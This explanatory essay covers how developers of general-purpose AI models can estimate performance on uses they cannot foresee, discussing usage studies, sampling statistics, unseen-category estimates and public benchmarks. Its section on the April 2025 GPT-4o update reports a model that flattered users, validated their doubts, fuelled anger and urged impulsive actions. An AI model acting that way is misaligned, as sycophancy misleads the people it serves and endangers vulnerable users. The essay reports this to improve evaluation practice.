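# How developers of general-purpose AI models can evaluate performance on uses they cannot foresee

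## What general-purpose models are and why their uses cannot be listed in advance

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks and be built into many different products. The chat assistants ChatGPT, from OpenAI, and Claude, from Anthropic, run on such models. The organisation that trains and releases a model is its developer. An organisation that uses the model for a particular task, often inside its own product, is a deployer. Examples of deployers are a bank that uses a model to answer customers' letters and a software firm that sells a contract-drafting tool built on another company's model. Developers test their models before release, so they have to choose the tests before anyone knows everything the model will be used for. Some uses will be unforeseen, meaning that the developer had not identified them when it chose its tests. For those uses, the developer can only infer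 how well the model will perform from its results on other tasks.

*Article 3* of the European Union's AI Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that shows "significant generality", is "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks" and can be integrated into a variety of other systems, however its maker puts it on the market. The definition excludes models still in research or prototyping. Because generality is hard to measure, regulators use a proxy. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model normally qualifies if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission allows exceptions for models above the threshold that lack generality and models below it that have it.

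Neither the definition nor the threshold includes a purpose, yet the same article defines the performance of an AI system as its ability "to achieve its intended purpose". One can test a contract-drafting tool against its intended purpose, but the Act attaches no such purpose to the model inside the tool.

### How testing works when the task is known

People's expectations of AI tests come mostly from systems built for one job, such as credit scoring. A lender might have records of 100,000 past loans, each with the applicant's file and whether the borrower repaid. The developer trains a model on 80,000 of them to predict repayment and keeps back the other 20,000. The model then scores those 20,000 files, and the developer compares each prediction with what happened. If 17,000 predictions are right, the accuracy is 85%. An auditor can use the same records to check whether the model is wrong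 more often for one group of applicants than for another.

In *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) attribute the strength of this procedure to three properties that come from having a single task. The test has a clear target because the model is trained to do the same thing it is used for, predicting repayment. Its scope is bounded because the lender knows what a loan application looks like and will give the model nothing else. It is also reproducible because a second evaluator with the same records, outputs and metric will get the same 85%.

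Held-out testing has limits even here. The 20,000 loans come from the same years and branches as the 80,000, so the 85% figure may not hold in a recession or a new country. The degree to which a test result holds in other tasks and settings is called external validity. But the lender can at least say what would have to stay the same for the figure to hold.

Wang and colleagues argue that all three properties are lost with general-purpose models, beginning with the target. A language model's basic training consists of predicting missing words in text. Developers can test that on held-out text too, but people don't buy models to fill gaps in sentences, and a good score doesn't show whether the model can draft a lease. Evaluators therefore try to measure broad abilities, such as reasoning or language understanding, with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, often multiple-choice questions,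 with a scoring rule that lets people compare models. The difficulty with benchmarks is construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers claim it measures. The lender hardly had this problem, since few people would doubt that a record of repayment measures repayment, but it is debatable whether 500 multiple-choice puzzles measure reasoning.

The scope of a general-purpose model cannot be defined in advance because nobody can specify the full range of inputs it will receive. One model may write children's stories, draft legal documents, help with code and screen applicants for jobs or flats, and it can fail differently in each case (an unsuitable scene, an invented fact, a security hole, an unfair rejection). A benchmark can cover only a sample of these uses. Wang and colleagues call the relationship between measured abilities and performance on specific real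 tasks "often quite tenuous", partly because benchmark tasks often do not resemble what people use the models for.

Their claim about reproducibility needs some narrowing. Two laboratories that run the same benchmark on the same version of a model, with the same settings, should get nearly the same score. But the score from the developer's set-up does not carry over to anyone else's. Deployers write their own instructions and often train the model further, and Wang and colleagues point out that the same model can then behave markedly differently on what looks like the same task. A test of the bare model also leaves out the users and the institution around it. Wang and colleagues call this omission the "framing trap" and consider it largely unavoidable at the level of the model, which is why they want regulators to target uses instead.

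### Where unforeseen uses come from

The most obvious reason developers cannot list every use in advance is the number of tasks. In January 2026, Anthropic's Economic Index, a recurring study of what people do with Claude, reported over 3,000 distinct work tasks in conversations on the company's chat site. The ten most common made up 24% of conversations, so excellent tests for all ten would cover only about a quarter of use, with the rest spread across some 3,000 other tasks. A single task category can also include very different work. For example, an investment memo on a gold mine shares little with one on a restaurant chain beyond its form.

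Deployers can adapt a model with a prompt, which is a written instruction, or by fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further on their own examples. They can fine-tune a model without knowing how the developer built it, and the developer may never learn that they did. Tools that let the model search, run programs or edit files also change the work it does. In the June edition of its Index, Anthropic (2026) compared blog posts and articles that people wrote with Claude in its chat and office products with those they wrote in Claude Code, a tool in which the model works through long jobs by itself. The requests were similar, but the median chat took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session contained a single human prompt. People also delegated more in Claude Code generally, and this held when Anthropic compared sessions that ran on the same class of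 model, so much of the difference came from the product around the model. Developers would learn little about single-prompt sessions from testing how well the model helps a person revise a draft.

Developers of general-purpose models can also be far removed from the people who use them. The maker of a credit-scoring system often builds it together with the customer. A general-purpose model may pass through a hosting company, a firm that fine-tunes it and another that builds the app before it reaches the user, and each of them shapes what people ask. This affects the use distribution, which is the full range of tasks that people give a model after release, weighted by how often each occurs. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026), a study of Microsoft's workplace assistant M365 Copilot Chat, classified just over 2% of prompts as informal exchange or entertainment. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji,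 Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that more than 70% of messages on ChatGPT's consumer service were unrelated to work. The categories are not identical (a question about one's own taxes is neither work nor entertainment), but a developer that knew only one of these products would have guessed badly about how people use the other.

A developer that runs its own chat service can study records of the conversations afterwards. If it instead publishes its model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, other people can run copies on their own machines in any country, and the developer receives no record of those conversations. The usage figures that companies publish also leave out some use. For example, the country data in OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) cover individuals' plans but not accounts managed by organisations.

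The ways people use a model also change after release, sometimes within weeks. Chatterji and colleagues found that non-work messages had grown from 53% of ChatGPT use to a larger majority. Anthropic (2026) reports that personal use of its chat site rose from 35% to 42% of conversations between November 2025 and February 2026, while coursework fell from 19% to 12%. Winter holidays and an influx of new, more casual users each explain part of that shift. On April 14, the day before the American filing deadline, tax conversations were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Developers also cause some of the changes themselves. After OpenAI released a new image generator in April 2026, the share of ChatGPT messages that involve images and other media rose to 7.8%.

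Individuals also broaden their use over time. In OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), users had doubled the number of distinct tasks they had tried six months after signing up. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the figure is a running total and cannot fall. The mix of uses also differs by place. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a separate study from the one of the same title by Chatterji and colleagues, found that work made up 18.5% of conversations in its Indian sample, against 27% worldwide in the earlier paper, though the Indian users were also younger and more often students. A developer can replay old conversations through a new model before release, but those conversations reflect users' past habits.

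### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. Most of what outsiders know about the testing comes from OpenAI's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter and agree. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as tailoring their responses to look good to the people who rate them, without improving the responses.

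OpenAI makes such updates by further training. In one stage, reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a set of reward signals rates them, and the training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model uses memory and included newer data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. The company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

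Before launch, OpenAI ran what it calls offline evaluations, which are sets of test questions on mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. Its safety tests mostly covered harm that a malicious user might do, along with some high-stakes questions about suicide or health. Experienced staff also spent time talking to the model, which the company internally calls "vibe checks". Lastly, a small number of real users got the new version in an A/B test, in which the company compares two versions by users' ratings, preferences and patterns of use.

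The offline evaluations generally looked good, and the users in the A/B test seemed to like the model. But some expert testers reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style. The hands-on testers did not flag sycophancy by name, and no launch test measured it, even though OpenAI's published principles for its models, the Model Spec, discourage it and company researchers were already studying emotional reliance and the mirroring of users. OpenAI launched the model on the strength of the evaluations and the A/B test despite the testers' concerns, and has since called that the wrong decision.

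The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, which OpenAI saw as raising risks for mental health and over-reliance. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. It added that 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT and that a single default personality could not suit them all.

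The A/B test was the part of the review closest to real use. Users asked their own questions, so uses that OpenAI had never thought of could come up. But the test measured user approval, which sycophantic models tend to get, so a larger sample would probably have led to the same wrong conclusion with more statistical confidence.

OpenAI said that one of its biggest lessons concerned people who use ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice", which it described as "something we didn't see as much even a year ago". This use had not been a primary focus. It was still a small share of the total, with relationships and personal reflection accounting for 1.9% of messages, according to the United Nations University summary *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*. At 2.5 billion messages a day, that is about 48 million. The category's boundary is loose, since a question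 about whether to leave one's job might be counted as practical guidance.

OpenAI had recognised this use by the time it launched its next main model, GPT-5, in August 2025, but its launch tests still did not cover emotional reliance or signs of delusion, psychosis and mania. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports results from later tests of both. On a scale where 1 means that no answer broke the company's rules, the August version scored 0.507 for emotional reliance and 0.273 for mental health. An October update scored 0.976 and 0.926. The August scores reveal a large weakness on hard cases that OpenAI had not measured at launch. They do not show how often ordinary conversations went wrong, because OpenAI built both tests from cases that its existing models handled badly.

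### Three kinds of ignorance

Everyone at OpenAI must have known that people ask chatbots for advice. The company lacked other knowledge, and it helps to distinguish the possible gaps because each takes different work to fill.

A developer may not know that a use exists. It will then have a test for that use only by luck, and it cannot count how many such uses it has missed. This is most likely with models that people download, because no record would reveal the use. More careful planning helps only a little. The developer has to observe real use or run tests broad enough to cover the unknown use by chance.

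A developer may know about a use without knowing how common it is. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives an idea of the difficulty. It estimates that in a given week 0.07% of active users and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and that 0.15% of users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* puts weekly users in the same period at 700 million, so 0.07% is about 490,000 people.

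Such estimates are fragile because even a small rate of false alarms can distort them. At a rate of 0.01%, 100 in every million messages contain the signs. A hypothetical detector that catches 90 of those and wrongly flags one in every thousand of the other messages will raise about 1,000 false alarms. Fewer than a tenth of its flags will be correct, and simply counting them would overstate the problem elevenfold. If the detector then improved and raised half as many false alarms, the estimate would fall by nearly half even if users behaved exactly as before. OpenAI compares the problem to screening for a rare disease, and warns that its figures may change materially as its methods improve. An error as large as the one in this example can lead a developer to make the wrong decision about how much testing a use deserves.

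In the remaining case, the developer knows the use, and perhaps its frequency, but has no agreed standard of success. It is easier to define whether a loan has been repaid than to decide what a model should say to someone who believes that aircraft are following them. More than 170 clinicians helped OpenAI work out answers to questions like the second. When clinicians judged whether particular answers were desirable or undesirable, they agreed with each other between 71% and 77% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from tossing coins. The experts shared a good deal of judgement, but the verdicts of a grader (the person, program or AI model that decides whether an answer is good) cannot be more certain than the standard used to reach them. Collecting more conversations does not solve this problem. The developer needs people who know the field and must decide what to do where they disagree.

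The GPT-4o failure belongs mostly under the last two headings. OpenAI had underestimated how much people relied on ChatGPT for personal matters. It also had a principle against sycophancy but had not made it a test that could stop a launch.

### How far broad categories help

Developers can predict some of how their models will be used. Chatterji and colleagues found that three topics, practical guidance, seeking information and writing, account for nearly 80% of ChatGPT conversations. In Microsoft's workplace product, requests for information and for polishing existing content make up almost 60% of prompts. Anthropic reported that almost all the tasks in its February 2026 sample had appeared in at least one earlier sample, and that far fewer tasks were new than in the previous sample. A developer could plan its tests around such categories and expect most of next year's conversations to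 fall under them.

This objection is largely right about ordinary use in a developer's own chat product, and a developer that ignored the evidence would waste tests. It is weaker as a claim about use in general. Anthropic sorts conversations with O*NET, an American catalogue of occupations and their tasks. A classifier with a fixed catalogue tends to put a new use under the closest existing entry, so it will identify few new uses even if there are many. A catalogue of paid occupations is also a poor fit for the 42% of conversations that were personal. By June, Anthropic itself was warning that chat transcripts no longer fully capture how people use AI, because so much of the work had moved into long tasks that the model carries out by itself.

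A category's share of conversations is also a poor guide to how high its stakes are. The signs of psychosis or mania that OpenAI looked for occur in about one message in 10,000, so a plan based on volume alone would have missed them.

The headings are also broad. "Practical guidance" can include a recipe, a training plan and advice on whether to stop taking a medicine, and a developer can foresee uses under this heading without having decided what a good answer about the medicine would be. A developer that foresees a narrower group of uses, such as medical questions, still has to pick a few hundred questions to test and leave the rest untested.

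## What a sample of tasks can show about untested uses

A developer can learn a good deal about the questions it leaves out of a test, provided it picks the ones it includes in the right way. It first needs to define what the test should estimate. Suppose the tasks people give a model are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. Let q₁ be the share of all requests that consist of task 1, and let s₁ be the model's average score on that task, from 0 for complete failure to 1 for complete success. The model's expected performance is

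E = q₁s₁ + q₂s₂ + q₃s₃ + …

with one term for every task in the use distribution. If 70% of requests were for emails, where the model scored 0.9, and 30% were tax questions, where it scored 0.6, expected performance would be 0.63 + 0.18 = 0.81.

No developer knows all the shares or all the scores, but a developer can still estimate E if it can draw requests at random from the whole use distribution. Tasks will then tend to appear in the sample in proportion to their shares, so the plain average of the sampled scores estimates E. That estimate covers the tasks missing from the sample as well as those in it.

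### Random samples and hand-picked sets

Suppose a developer draws 200 tasks at random, and the model's scores have a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation (a measure of how much they vary) of 0.20. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the usual formulas. The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of tasks, here 0.20/√200, or about 0.014. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 0.028, on either side of the mean, so it runs from 0.772 to 0.828. If the developer repeated this process many times, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true average. The formula does not include the total number of tasks the sample is drawn from, so 200 random tasks estimate the average about as precisely for three million tasks as for three thousand.

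The arithmetic depends on how the developer collected the tasks. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) lists three standard conditions for generalising from a test set: the model must be independent of the test data, the items must be independent draws from one distribution, and there must be enough of them. Breaking the second condition can make a score look much more precise than it is. On DROP, a reading test with several questions on each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was about three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent, because a model that misreads a passage tends to get several questions about it wrong.

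Miller treats benchmark questions as random draws from a larger, unseen population of questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US standards institute NIST, separates two quantities that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is performance on the questions in the benchmark. Generalized accuracy is performance on the wider universe of similar questions, so it still doesn't cover questions unlike those in the benchmark. According to NIST's summary of the work, *New Report*, generalized accuracy has wider uncertainty intervals, and two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy without differing significantly in generalized accuracy.

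If the developer picked its 200 tasks by hand, the formula would still return 2.8 points, but nobody could say which population the interval described. This problem is common. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) found that 27.0% of the language-model benchmarks it reviewed used convenience sampling, which takes whatever items are readily available. For example, a benchmark might reuse an exam written for students without calculators, with numbers chosen to make the arithmetic easy. Only 17.1% used random sampling or stratified sampling, which divides tasks into groups and draws at random from each.

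Making a hand-picked set larger does not remove its bias. Kawano, Li and Parker (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation*, tested this on PRISM, a collection of conversations in which users had rated their satisfaction with every response, so the true averages were known. They drew samples in which responses the user had rejected were about twice as likely to appear as the others, then analysed the samples as if they were random. The error persisted as the samples grew. The 95% intervals contained the true average far less than 95% of the time, because a larger sample gives a narrower interval around the same wrong value.

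Kawano and colleagues recommend that each task have a known chance of selection above zero, though the chances need not be equal. The evaluator then weights each score by the inverse of that chance, so a developer can test rare tasks more heavily and correct for it afterwards. Unforeseen uses can fail this condition because developers draw test tasks from a sampling frame, which is a list or record such as a log of last month's conversations. A use that is missing from the frame has no chance of selection, and weighting cannot correct for its absence.

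### Failures and categories that have not appeared

Suppose a developer runs 300 random trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 trials would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. *Missing data as data* gives a shortcut for this calculation, called the rule of three. After n trials with no events, the 95% interval for the event's rate runs from 0 to 3/n. To lower the bound to 0.01%, the developer would need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

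A bound of 1% is weak for a product as large as ChatGPT, since 1% of its 2.5 billion daily messages is 25 million. The bound also covers only failures that the grader can recognise. If the grader catches half of all failures, the 1% bound becomes about 2%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, similarly advises readers of a "zero events" result to ask how thoroughly anyone looked.

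A related method estimates how much use falls outside the categories a developer has seen. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces it to work by Alan Turing and Irving Good at Bletchley Park in the 1940s. *The Missing Mass Problem* (2011) defines the Good-Turing estimate as the number of categories that occur exactly once, divided by the sample size. In a third invented example, 300 categories occur exactly once in 10,000 logged requests, so about 3% (300/10,000) of further requests should fall in categories not yet seen.

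This works because a request removed at random from the log can stand in for the next one to arrive. There is a 3% chance that the removed request was the only one in its category, in which case the remaining 9,999 requests include none from that category.

With a sample of 10,000 requests, the method estimates the unseen share fairly precisely in absolute terms. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) gives a bound under which the true unseen share has less than a 2% chance of exceeding its expected value by two percentage points or more. Relative error is harder to control. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) reports that no estimator of the unseen share is consistent for every distribution, so an estimate of 0.01% could be wrong by a large factor.

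If the categories are broad, new uses get counted under existing ones and the estimate is too low. The method also assumes that future requests come from the same distribution as the logged ones, though use shifts over time. Even if the 3% is right, the developer can't use it to work out what the unseen requests are or how well the model will handle them.

### Bounds when nothing is known about part of the use

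A developer that knows nothing about part of the use distribution can still put limits on the model's average performance. In a fourth invented example, 90% of use resembles the tests, the model scores 0.95 on it, and the developer knows nothing about the other 10%. Overall performance is 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.855 if the model fails at everything in that 10%, and 0.855 + 0.1 = 0.955 if it succeeds at everything. The range is as wide as the unknown share, so further tests on the familiar 90% would not narrow it.

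Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) argue in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that when evidence supports only a range, an institution should ask whether its proposed action is justified throughout that range. On these figures, a deployer whose use matches the overall mix could go ahead if it needs an average of 0.85, but could not yet decide if it needs 0.90. A deployer whose entire use lies in the unknown 10% learns nothing, since its score could be anywhere from 0 to 1.

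An assumption about the unfamiliar tasks can narrow the range. If the developer has reason to believe that the model scores at least 0.60 on them, the lower limit rises from 0.855 to 0.915. Mukundan and colleagues want anyone who relies on such an assumption to state it and defend it with domain knowledge.

### Why some assumption is necessary

Test scores alone cannot supply the assumption needed to predict performance on untested uses. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) gives an example from legal work. Suppose a model does well on questions that come with the relevant legal text attached. It could be described as "good at legal reasoning" or, equally well, as "good at answering questions about supplied text". These descriptions predict different results when a lawyer asks the model to find the current authorities and write a memo, and another thousand questions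 with text attached might not show which is right.

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert proved in the 1990s, put this in mathematical form. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) restates the result as follows. If every possible problem is equally likely, all learning algorithms perform equally well on average. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives an example in which someone predicts each morning for three days whether the oatmeal will be tasty. Whatever rule the person follows, across the eight possible sequences of tasty and not tasty it is right every day in one, wrong once in three, wrong twice in three and wrong every day in one, so its average error is one half. A rule that expects tomorrow to be like today therefore does no better than a rule that expects the opposite.

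The same reasoning applies if the mornings are tasks and "tasty" means the model succeeds. If every pattern of success and failure were equally likely, a developer that had seen a model succeed on 199 tasks would still have to give it a 50% chance on the next. Expecting a higher chance means assuming that some patterns are more likely than others, for instance that a model which can summarise contracts can probably summarise court rulings.

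The no-free-lunch theorems are a reason to state one's assumptions rather than to give up on prediction. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that a uniform distribution assumes a world in which nobody can learn anything, however many examples they see, so all methods perform equally well on average there. Wolpert does not claim that the real world is like this, or that the theorems are an argument for assuming a uniform distribution. He holds that an algorithm's success depends on how well it is aligned with the problems it actually meets.

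Wolpert holds that anyone who prefers one algorithm must argue for a distribution that favours it, and that pointing out that the world is not uniform is not enough. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert has given no good reason to start from the uniform distribution, and that people can justify a method relative to a model of the problem at hand. Their position is more useful to a developer because it doesn't require proof that the world is orderly in general. A developer that has tested a model on contracts, for example, has to give reasons for thinking that rulings resemble contracts in the ways that matter, and it can check by testing some rulings.

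The interval in the first example is not an exception to the theorems, even though it required no view about which tasks resemble each other, because its guarantee is of a different kind. Whatever the true pattern of scores, about 95% of the samples an evaluator could draw give an interval that contains the average. Wolpert calls this reasoning backwards, because it fixes the unknown truth and averages over samples, when the evaluator has one known sample and wants the truth. Statisticians have long argued about this, but on either view the guarantee covers the average over the sampled population, not any particular untested task.

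### Task Priors

Patel and Balestriero (2025), in *taskpriors*, state the assumption about untested tasks explicitly and use it in their calculations. Their method applies to models that turn images into lists of numbers, called features, which other people use to build classifiers. A task here is a way of labelling a fixed set of images, such as by whether they show cats or dogs, or indoor or outdoor scenes.

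The evaluator first describes each labelling by its pairs of images, setting G to 1 if the two images share a label and 0 if they do not. The evaluator then picks a reference model and uses its features to calculate a similarity K for each pair. Labellings that group similar images together get a higher probability. For a single pair, the chance of sharing a label is σ(K/T), where the function σ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and T is a setting called the temperature. The chance is 88% when K/T = 2 and 12% when K/T = −2. As the temperature rises, the distribution approaches the uniform distribution used in the no-free-lunch theorems.

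The model under test has its own similarity M for each pair. Its score on a labelling is the sum of M over all pairs that share a label, which is high when the model's features group the images as the labels do. Patel and Balestriero prove that, with a suitable measure of similarity, the better this agreement, the lower the squared error of the best simple classifier built on the features. Because they treat the pairs as independent, they can calculate the mean and variance of the score over all labellings without training anything:

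mean = the sum over all pairs of M × σ(K/T)

variance = the sum over all pairs of M² × σ(K/T) × (1 − σ(K/T))

They applied the formulas to a selection of image models, using 8,192 pictures from the standard mini-ImageNet collection. Models with a higher mean tended to have a lower variance, so the better ones were also more consistent across tasks. As a check, they sampled labellings from the distribution and trained simple classifiers on the features of 33 models. The same pattern appeared, and the calculated scores correlated imperfectly with the classifiers' accuracy.

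EfficientNet, a family of image models, ranked best, ahead of newer designs, but the reference model was itself an EfficientNet. In further tests by Patel and Balestriero, a model generally got a higher mean when it also served as the reference. The ranking may therefore partly reflect the choice of reference, so a developer would want to repeat the ranking with several reference models.

Patel and Balestriero say that the method has yet to be shown to work on language models, and it is likely to be difficult to apply to open-ended tasks. All the image tasks share one set of inputs and differ only in how they divide it into classes. Drafting a lease and repairing a program have different inputs, and neither has a short list of possible answers. The quality of a lease also can't be reduced to whether it belongs in the same class as another document. A developer can still specify a distribution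 over tasks and report the variation in performance along with the mean, but would need another way to construct the distribution and score the answers.

### Generality as a measure

*On the Measure of a Model* (Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard, 2025) proposes that evaluators measure generality, meaning the breadth and consistency of performance across tasks, instead of intelligence. Its first definition of generality is the expected performance E from the start of this section. The paper argues that this average is insufficient because two models with the same average might fail on different tasks. If one fails only on the hardest tasks and the other on trivial ones, their averages will diverge when the mix of difficulty changes. The paper therefore plots a model's success against task difficulty and measures how widely its successes spread along that scale. Its second measure of generality is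 1 divided by the spread.

The curve is useful, but the generality score taken from it can be misleading. Under the formula, a model that solves everything up to difficulty 1 and nothing harder scores about 3.5. A model that solves everything up to difficulty 2 scores about 1.2, although it can do everything the first can and more. Evaluators would need to report the score together with the difficulty the model reaches.

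Dhar and colleagues also argue, correctly, that testing on many tasks makes estimates more precise, but they overstate the gain. They conclude that the error shrinks with the total number of questions across all tasks, although an earlier step in their proof shows that the number of tasks sets a separate limit. Suppose a model's true scores vary between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.20, and a developer tests ten random tasks. Even with unlimited questions on each, the standard error is 0.20/√10, or about 0.063, compared with about 0.014 for 200 tasks. A developer interested in untested uses therefore gains more from adding tasks than from adding questions to existing tasks.

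### Rare uses that matter

Expected performance weights each use by how often it occurs, regardless of its stakes. Suppose a model fails on 4% of routine requests, which make up 99% of the total, and on 20% of requests about medicines, which make up the other 1%. Its average success rate is about 96%. Reducing the failure rate for medical requests to 4% would raise that average by less than 0.2 percentage points. But if a medical failure does 100 times as much harm as a routine one, medical requests account for more than four fifths of the expected harm.

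Stable results can hide the same problem. Reynolds constructs a test of 100 items that a developer runs before and after a change in conditions. Neither the average nor any single item's result changes, but ten items have a severe expected loss both times. In another hypothetical case from Reynolds, a law firm tests an assistant on two types of employment request. After lawyers review the memos, 1 of 200 on termination clauses has a serious defect, compared with 18 of 200 on reasonable notice. The combined rate is just under 5%, well above the 0.5% for termination clauses and well below the 9% for reasonable notice.

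The usual remedy is to sample each important use separately. Three hundred trials on medical questions without a failure would put the failure rate for those questions below about 1%. The same number of trials spread over all requests would include only about three medical questions. Sampling each use separately takes a lot of work when there are many uses. Kawano and colleagues reduce this work by pulling uncertain estimates towards a pattern shared by all the groups, which improved accuracy in both of their test cases. But estimates for the groups with the fewest graded examples move furthest towards the shared pattern, so the estimate for a rare use that behaves unlike the others can be too favourable.

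A developer can draw a separate sample only for a use it has identified. An unforeseen use can be tested only if it appears in the general sample. If that use makes up one request in 10,000, there is a 97% chance that a random sample of 300 tasks will not include it.

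## Public benchmarks and what they cover

A random sample has to be drawn from a record of use, and the developer of a new model may not have a suitable one. Public benchmarks are available, and many are free to download with their questions, answers and scoring rules. Researchers wrote most of them to compare models. The scores now also appear in launch announcements, purchasing guidelines and policy papers, where readers often take them as a guide to what a model can do in general.

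### How a benchmark is made and scored

To make a benchmark, researchers choose something to measure, a task that should reveal it and a rule for scoring the answers. *Measuring what Matters* gives the example of GSM8K, which was designed to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to solve grade-school word problems with short answers, and a model gets a mark only if its answer matches the key exactly.

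For that review, 29 experts read 445 articles, most of them recent, that introduced language-model benchmarks. Benchmark makers wrote at least some questions by hand in 43.3% of cases, reused material from older benchmarks in 42.6%, and had a language model generate some questions in 31.2%. Exact matching was by far the most common scoring rule, and 81.3% of benchmarks used it at least in part. It costs little to run, and two laboratories that apply it to the same answers get the same score. But it only works for questions with one short correct answer, which rules out most letters, plans and advice. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, though newer tests such as GDPval and the Remote Labor Index do, drawing on professional work.

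Public benchmarks have two advantages for a developer that doesn't know how people will use its model. First, they cover more fields than most companies could write good questions for. MMLU, a standard test of knowledge, has 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, and Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions from specialists. Second, because everyone can use the same questions, a developer can compare its model's score with those of its competitors' models and its own previous model. If the new model does worse in one subject, the developer has a reason to investigate, even if it knows of no user who depends on that subject.

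### BIG-bench and HELM

In 2022 two large projects tried to make this kind of testing much broader. BIG-bench, which researchers at Google organised, collected more than 200 tasks from hundreds of contributors. BIG-Bench Hard, a later selection of 23 tasks on which models struggled, also became a standard benchmark.

HELM, from Stanford University, arranged its core tests in a grid, with scenarios as rows and seven measures as columns. A scenario was a task with a particular kind of text, such as summarising news articles. The measures were accuracy, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. Readers could see from the grid that an accurate model might still be fragile or unfair, and empty cells showed which combinations had not been tested.

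Broad coverage made the HELM benchmark expensive to run. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) reports that one run on 30 models cost $38,000 in fees for commercial models and used 20,000 hours of data-centre chip time for open ones, although two companies waived their fees. By contrast, a researcher could run some older language benchmarks on a laptop within a few hours.

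Each row of HELM's grid is a scenario that somebody thought of, so its coverage of unforeseen uses is limited. Awan, Munaf and Noor (2026) write in *Beyond Benchmarks* that HELM and BIG-bench both remain restricted to what a program can score automatically.

### Whether a broad score measures a general ability

Weidinger and colleagues think that people expect far too much of public benchmark suites. Because general-purpose models have no single task to test, evaluators have often settled for vague targets such as "general intelligence". Deborah Raji and others made this complaint in 2021. Adding more tasks doesn't remove the problem, because evaluators still pick the tasks by hand.

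Weidinger and colleagues compare unforeseen uses of AI with off-label prescribing, in which doctors give a drug for a purpose that the regulator has not approved. They consider problems from such uses nearly impossible to anticipate before release, which is why medicine relies on reports collected afterwards. For example, a US database of such reports helped researchers link a COVID-19 vaccine to inflammation of the heart muscle. Regulators then issued a warning and adjusted the recommended dosage for the group most affected, males aged 12 to 17. Weidinger and colleagues want AI evaluators to revise their tests in the same way, using what they learn from real use. *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks* (Vanschoren, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, similarly warns that fixed benchmarks may miss unforeseen and complex harmful interactions.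 It recommends adding red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave, and monitoring after release.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether benchmarks measure what their makers claim. Two benchmarks of the same ability should rank models in a similar order, and benchmarks of different abilities should agree less. Desai and colleagues ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks, 17 of capabilities and 39 of safety. They grouped the benchmarks by what the makers claimed to measure, such as reasoning, knowledge or bias, and compared the rankings within and between groups.

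Benchmarks of the same safety concept often agreed only weakly on how models ranked. Capability benchmarks from different groups, such as "reasoning" and "knowledge", often agreed as strongly as those from the same group, so these tests may not measure reasoning and knowledge as separate things. In some cases, benchmarks with the same format agreed better than benchmarks of the same concept. BBQ-accuracy, a widely used measure of social bias, ranked models more like the reasoning benchmarks than like the other bias benchmarks. Companies often report no other bias result for their commercial models.

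Weak agreement does not prove that a benchmark is bad, because two makers may mean different but equally reasonable things by "safety", as Desai and colleagues point out. But the label is then a poor basis for prediction, so a developer cannot assume that a model with a high score on a reasoning benchmark will do well in a new use that also seems to need reasoning.

Benchmark makers often leave readers to judge whether a benchmark measures what it is meant to. *Measuring what Matters* reviewed benchmark articles and found that 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53.4% gave any evidence that the benchmark measured the right thing, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

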